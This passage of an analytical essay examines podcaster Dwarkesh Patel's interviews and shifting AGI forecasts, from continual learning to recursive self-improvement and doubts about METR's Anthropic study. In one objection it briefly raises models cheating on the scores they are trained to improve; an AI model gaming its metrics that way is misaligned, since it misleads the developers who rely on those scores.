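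The February transcript supports him. Patel asked Amodei why America and China shouldn't both have a country of geniuses. When Amodei said that two evenly matched powers might be unstable, Patel called this an argument against letting anyone else have AI at all. He asked whether Amodei was saying that the Chinese Communist Party couldn't be allowed to exist after AGI. He also said that engaging with China in the 1970s and 1980s had been right because it made a billion people better off without requiring their government to change first. Anyone who heard only the Amodei episode could have taken Patel for an opponent of export controls. Mowshowitz suspected that Patel mostly believed what he told Huang, and he may have, but he had made a serious case for the other side two months earlier.

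Patel was still harder on Huang. He never explicitly asked Amodei for a concession, and their February conversation has more jokes. This is partly because Amodei usually granted part of an objection and then answered the rest, which gave Patel less reason to repeat himself.

Patel's habit of opposing his guests explains much that otherwise looks inconsistent, such as his arguing for fast progress against Erdil and for slow progress against Amodei. It doesn't explain which opposing view he picks when there is more than one. He could have disagreed with Amodei on regulation by wanting more or less of it, and he argued for less.

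### The sceptics of scaling

If Patel were promoting the labs' view, we would expect him to be tougher on people who doubt it than on people who share it. The best evidence that he was tougher on doubters is his June 2024 interview with Chollet, who argued that LLMs mostly retrieve memorised patterns and that intelligence is the ability to handle something new. Patel brought up one counterexample after another, including a model that had learned from a grammar book to translate a language with only a couple of hundred speakers. He also asked what Chollet would say if a model reached 80% on ARC-AGI, Chollet's own test, within a year. Chollet agreed that this might mean AGI was on the way, depending on how the model had done it. In the episode notes, Patel described his approach as Socratic grilling.

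The question turned out to be a good one. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the test, using a very large amount of computing power. Chollet called it a breakthrough but not AGI.

In September 2025, Sutton was at least as hard to persuade as Huang. He said that LLMs imitate people and have no goals of their own, so they are the wrong starting point for a machine that learns from experience. Patel suggested that a model could get its basic knowledge from imitation and learn the rest from experience, as children seem to. Sutton denied that children learn mainly by imitation, and they talked past each other for long stretches. About a week later, Patel published a reflection in which he said he understood Sutton's view much better than he had during the interview. He still thought imitation and learning from experience could work together, but he agreed that Sutton had identified real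 gaps, including models' inability to learn on the job.

Patel was easier on Karpathy that October, mostly asking him to explain why he thought useful AI agents would take about a decade. They did argue over Karpathy's prediction that economic growth would stay at its usual rate of about 2% a year even with AGI. Patel insisted that machines able to do any job would be different from earlier inventions, and Karpathy replied that Patel was assuming a sudden jump with no precedent.

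Patel did push Chollet and Sutton hard on the foundations of their views, but he also raised the same basic questions with Amodei, citing Sutton. Near the start of the February interview, he asked why labs needed billions of dollars' worth of special training environments to teach models Excel and PowerPoint if the models were going to learn as people do. Sutton, he said, would say that the labs were scaling the wrong thing. Amodei admitted there was "a genuine puzzle here" but guessed that it didn't matter. Patel asked again, mentioning companies that teach models to use Slack, a description that closely fits Mechanize, in which he has invested. Later he questioned Amodei about on-the-job learning for another quarter of an hour. Other podcast hosts were by then asking Amodei about Patel's essay on the subject, and Patel told him he found this funny.

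The sceptics Chollet and Sutton still had to show why the current approach would fail, whereas Amodei mainly had to show why it would succeed in one year and not ten. Before asking Amodei about the date, Patel told him, "Nobody at this point disagrees we're going to achieve AGI this century." Later in the same interview, however, Patel said that their 2023 conversation had aged badly because he kept asking questions that assumed some decisive moment two or three years away.

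### Who is still missing

The podcast covers a wider range of views on AI than the book did. Its November 2026 episodes with Christiano, Kokotajlo and Erdil included a case for a pause and a case for longer timelines, but neither episode included anyone who thinks the whole discussion is misconceived. Brown, the September panelists, Christiano, Kokotajlo and Erdil differ on nearly everything else, but they all treat machines that could replace most human work as something to plan for. None of them is known mainly for studying the harm AI does now, for example to people wrongly refused benefits by an automated system or to artists whose work the labs trained on. Some people do disagree that AGI is coming this century, including Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who rejects the AGI premise altogether. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that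 talk of thinking machines is mostly a way of selling products.

Absences like these affect Patel's questions as well as the balance of the guest list, because he uses what he learns from one guest to question the next. Amodei had to answer Sutton's objection because Sutton had been on the show five months earlier. No guest had explained copyright or job losses to Patel in similar depth, and he didn't ask Amodei about either.

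## What Patel's own essays and forecasts say

Patel argues against his guests, so his questions are a poor guide to what he believes. His essays are a better guide because he gives dates for his forecasts and has since had to retract some of what he wrote.

### Models that don't learn on the job

On 2 June 2025 Patel (2025) published *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. His argument draws on more than a hundred hours he had spent trying to get LLMs to tidy up transcripts, find clips to post and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these short, language-only tasks. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing small things and working out what the audience liked. The models couldn't improve this way because they lost whatever they picked up during a session and began the next with the abilities they had when training ended.

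The missing ability is continual learning, or learning from experience as an employee does. Patel compared using an LLM to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has never played. Some tools already carried a summary from one session to the next, but he expected that to work badly outside programming because much of what a worker knows never gets written down.

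Patel wrote that he thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped that day. He was contradicting Bricken, a friend at Anthropic who helps supply his ideas and who had said on the podcast that even stalled AI should automate white-collar work within five years.

He gave two forecasts on which he would take an even bet:

- by 2028, AI can do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including chasing receipts across websites, emailing people for invoices and filing the form;
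- by 2032, AI learns on the job as easily and quickly as a human in any white-collar work, so that after six months an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a person would.

Patel stressed how unsure he was, and called a dangerous superintelligence in 2028 "a totally plausible outcome". He also expected the yearly odds of AGI to drop after 2030, because labs had been increasing the computing power used in training more than fourfold a year and would run short of chips, electricity and money. In an interview about *The Scaling Era*, the Limitless Podcast gave his estimate as a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, which is consistent with that expectation.

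Two replies under Patel's essay show how small the disagreement was. One commenter, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows, expected an intelligence explosion around 2028 and wrote that the two timelines "aren't that different". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, also had a median of roughly 2032 for "things going crazy". He guessed that AI would fully automate AI research before it matched the best humans at learning on the job. Both commenters made the argument that Patel adopted seventeen months later.

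### The argument from revenue

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) made the argument about training environments that he later put to Amodei. If models would soon learn to use Excel by themselves, the labs were wasting their money on these environments, and if they wouldn't, AGI was not close. Patel is an investor in Mechanize, which sells such environments, so this was an odd argument for him to publish, although the company does well for as long as models need them.

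Some people told him that the labs only had to train an AI to do AI research, and it could then work out how to learn from experience. Patel found this "super implausible". People had tried and failed for most of a century to find the algorithm for AGI, and he didn't see how a system without a child's basic ability to learn would find it.

He defined AGI here as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and expected it "in the next decade or two". He argued that the labs' revenue showed it hadn't arrived. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he reasoned that firms would willingly pay trillions for a replacement. The labs' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low, which he took as a sign that the models were nowhere near as capable as the workers. He called the usual explanation for the labs' modest sales, that companies are slow to adopt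 new technology, "cope". Companies routinely hire strangers even though it is hard to tell the good ones from the bad, he argued, and a model that really worked like a person could read a firm's messages in minutes and get started.

This is a reasonable argument about the models of 2025, though the arithmetic is loose. A ten-thousandth of $30 trillion is $3 billion, and two months later Amodei gave Patel a revenue figure of about $10 billion for Anthropic alone. The gap was probably closer to a thousandfold. The argument is weaker on dates, because revenue growing tenfold a year, as Anthropic's had been, would close a thousandfold gap in three years. Patel didn't expect the gap to close that quickly. He forecast that by 2030 the labs would be earning hundreds of billions of dollars and would have made real progress on continual learning, but would not have automated all knowledge work. He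 thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

### A sceptic by local standards

Patel's December essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site was subtitled "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". "Among Silicon Valley types, I'm seen as a sceptic," he told TRIGGERnometry, a British interview show, in May 2026. He said they expected AI to be able to do anything a human can almost immediately, while he thought it would take five to ten years.

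TRIGGERnometry's write-up then treated the label as a credential, on the grounds that people who make AI profit when others believe in it, so the same message means more coming from a sceptic. That may be a more effective kind of AGI-boosting than anything Patel's critics have described. To a listener in London, a prediction of human-level AI within a decade sounds like a doubter's reluctant admission, but this one came from an investor in an AI start-up. Patel had at least said that he was a sceptic only among a certain crowd.

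People who followed AI closely criticised Patel from both directions. Miessler (2025), in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, called Patel's hundred hours with AI tools a "skill issue". He said he and most people he knew in AI spent that long with the tools every week or two, and that anyone whose preferences vanished after each session hadn't turned on the memory features. He was right that the complaint about forgetting sounded dated. But Patel had already explained why he doubted stored notes would help, and a note that an editor likes short clips is not the same as the skill of choosing good ones. Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was also less sceptical than Patel.

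Yarrow Bouchard, who thinks AI is a bubble, praised the December essay for attacking the idea of an automated researcher, which Bouchard called borderline supernatural. Bouchard also thought Patel was "astronomically too optimistic" about AI's economic impact by 2030 and too focused on continual learning as the one problem left to solve. Within a year, Patel had given up his argument against the automated researcher, the part of the essay Bouchard liked best.

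### From mathematics to AI research

On 13 November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thought AI was a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers. He expected superintelligence to follow by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

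Patel's timeline had changed less than it sounds. In May he expected AI that could do what people do to arrive between 2031 and 2036. He had changed his mind more about what would arrive and how, because he now believed in recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster.

AI's progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. In 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 it could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 the 88-hour result that Patel had discussed with Brown settled the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize.

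Patel quoted the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that AI had become good at proofs but had shown little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He also argued that these abilities matter less in AI research. Mathematicians mostly want to understand something, he said, whereas a lab wants to know which recipe trains a better model, and working through thousands of well-defined questions would be enormously useful for that. His example was the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's LLMs. Douglas, his friend at Anthropic, has a half-finished blog post on how people could have invented it two years sooner.

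The argument depends on how checkable AI research is. A computer can check a formal proof completely and with little compute. To find out whether a new training method works, a lab has to train a model with it, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Patel's comparison is convincing for jobs like making code run faster, but less so for inventing a way for models to learn from experience, which he had said was missing. A month earlier, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert made much the same distinction in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He thought models would be superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years, which would make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

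As the last step in his argument, Patel expects automated researchers to make algorithmic progress "radically faster". He says AIs already work at about ten times human speed, in a passage quoted by the economics blogger Noah Smith. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, sets this beside a finding by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that AI progress had accelerated but each unit of it cost more than the last. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, had made a related argument in September that, with diminishing returns, each gain in AI's ability adds less speed than the one before. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, a million tireless researchers could still produce a fairly ordinary rate of progress.

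### Where the evidence came from

Some of Patel's evidence about AI research comes from companies that benefit if people believe it. OpenAI reported that coding agent use among the heaviest-using tenth of its researchers rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Those figures measure how much the researchers used the agents but provide little evidence of what they gained from them. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, by the company's own definition of leading, up from under 1% in February.

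METR's assessment carries more weight because its staff spent three months inside Anthropic. They estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic was also due to list its shares about a fortnight after the report came out, and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, posted on the forum LessWrong, invertedpassion (2026) also raised the redactions and the listing, but still concluded that a crude form of self-improvement had begun. Smith noted that METR had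 relied on Anthropic's internal index of capability instead of the better-known public one. When Patel introduced the finding, he called METR an independent evaluation organisation and mentioned none of these points. He should have mentioned them, because the finding is the best evidence he has about AI research itself.

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the newsletter Beyond Imitation, first endorsed METR's findings but later had doubts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argued that METR had ruled out faster growth in computing for training but not for experiments. A lab whose researchers became more productive would surely give them more computing for experiments, so part of the acceleration may come from added hardware.

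He also doubted the size of AI's contribution. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had said the latest model made them as much as twelve times faster. Tadepalli calculated that if even a sevenfold gain were real, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, the median researcher would give up only 40% of colleagues to keep the newest AI. Using his model, Tadepalli estimated from this answer that people were working about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress was only 10–12% faster, though he expected the true figure to be somewhat higher. OpenAI's question compared the newest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so it leaves out any help researchers were already getting from GPT-5.2.

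Patel's evidence is most solid in mathematics, but his forecast isn't about mathematics. Anyone can check mathematical results, even when the labs' models produced them. The week after Patel's essay, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, and others verified the proof. Williams (2026) also recalls, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, that in 2022 a group of forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning an Olympiad gold by 2025.

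### Replies to Jim and Cindy Wu

On 24 November, Patel went through readers' objections with Max Farrens, his general manager. A commenter called Jim, who used AI every day at work, had seen nothing like what Patel described and asked whether Patel had "a real job" in which he did the same. Patel said that he used AI daily and that whether he had a real job was debatable. He agreed with most of Jim's observations, saying that current models were worse than humans at almost everything and that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He claimed that AI good at AI research would bring as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that this would produce generally capable systems.

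That answers Jim if he meant that AI can't be close to automating research because it is poor at office work. It doesn't explain why one more leap of that size should be enough. By Patel's account, AI still can't do a video editor's job after all the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, and that job was his test of continual learning in June 2025.

Cindy Wu raised a more technical objection, that before AI can improve a score, somebody has to choose one that measures the right thing and that the model can't cheat on. She thought this was most of the work of making AGI and that Patel had skipped it. Patel replied with examples of possible scores. One was how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, aims to improve. Others were how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game and whether an AI that had read nothing later than 1700 could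 work out general relativity. He added that advances in learning methods tend to spread to other tasks, as the transformer did after starting as a way to translate languages.

Patel is right that good measures exist, and text prediction is a hard one to dispute. But in December he had complained that models were getting more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, and more useful at the rate people with long timelines predicted. This gap between rising scores and slower gains in usefulness is Wu's problem.

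Patel had also studied data himself. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, spending between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 on computing. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did, mostly through filtering and synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do this work without knowing any other field, so AI could plausibly take it over. The study is a substantive answer to Wu on pre-training, but Wu was also asking about the environments in which models practise tasks after pre-training. On those, Patel had quoted Beren Millidge in his December essay about the billions of dollars labs spend paying doctors and other experts to write questions and example answers.

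### New evidence or old friends

There is a good case that Patel simply followed the evidence. Two years before the essay, he had asked Amodei why models that knew so much never connected ideas from different fields to discover something. In May 2026 he was still telling TRIGGERnometry that models were "not amazing at discovery". That summer he opened an interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, by saying that whatever happened in mathematics would show what was coming elsewhere. He had named the missing ability, and mathematics as the place to look for it, before the biggest results arrived and well before METR published anything about Anthropic.

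There is also a decent case that Patel drifted back towards his friends' opinion, and he once made a similar argument himself. In June 2025, after some weeks outside the Bay Area, he said on Chris Williamson's podcast that people in AI were "getting high on their own supply" about timelines, as Miessler reported. By November 2026, many of those people were shortening their forecasts together. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, counted Patel among those who did so after METR's report. Mowshowitz thought the direction was right but worried that some were overreacting, and asked what they had expected METR to find. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, had written in September that San Francisco's AI scene "amplifies any AI concern". Patel also thanked Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the essay.

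Patel's friends at the labs may hear the news first, so their influence doesn't make his forecast wrong. The mathematics explains why he moved towards shorter timelines, but it explains less well why he settled on 2030, where his friends' influence is more likely to have mattered.

One way to check whether Patel's friends shaped his views is to compare him with people who have different friends. Williams, a philosopher who describes himself as a responsible sceptic, agreed with the enthusiasts about AI's direction but doubted the speed and scale they predicted. Erdil has talked to Patel for years, yet his views changed much less than Patel's. Patel's notes for the podcast two weeks after the essay put Erdil's probability that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and his median date for full automation at 2040. In April 2025, Erdil's date for the automation of remote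 work alone had been around 2045.

A better check would be whether Patel lengthens his timeline as readily as he shortened it. If someone shows that extra computing power explains much of Anthropic's acceleration, or if people still direct most AI research at the end of 2028, an honest forecaster should add years to his estimate even if his friends keep theirs. Patel has also left two incompatible forecasts for 2030 on the record. In one, the labs earn hundreds of billions of dollars and people still do much of the knowledge work. In the other, AI is at least as good as the best expert in every field.
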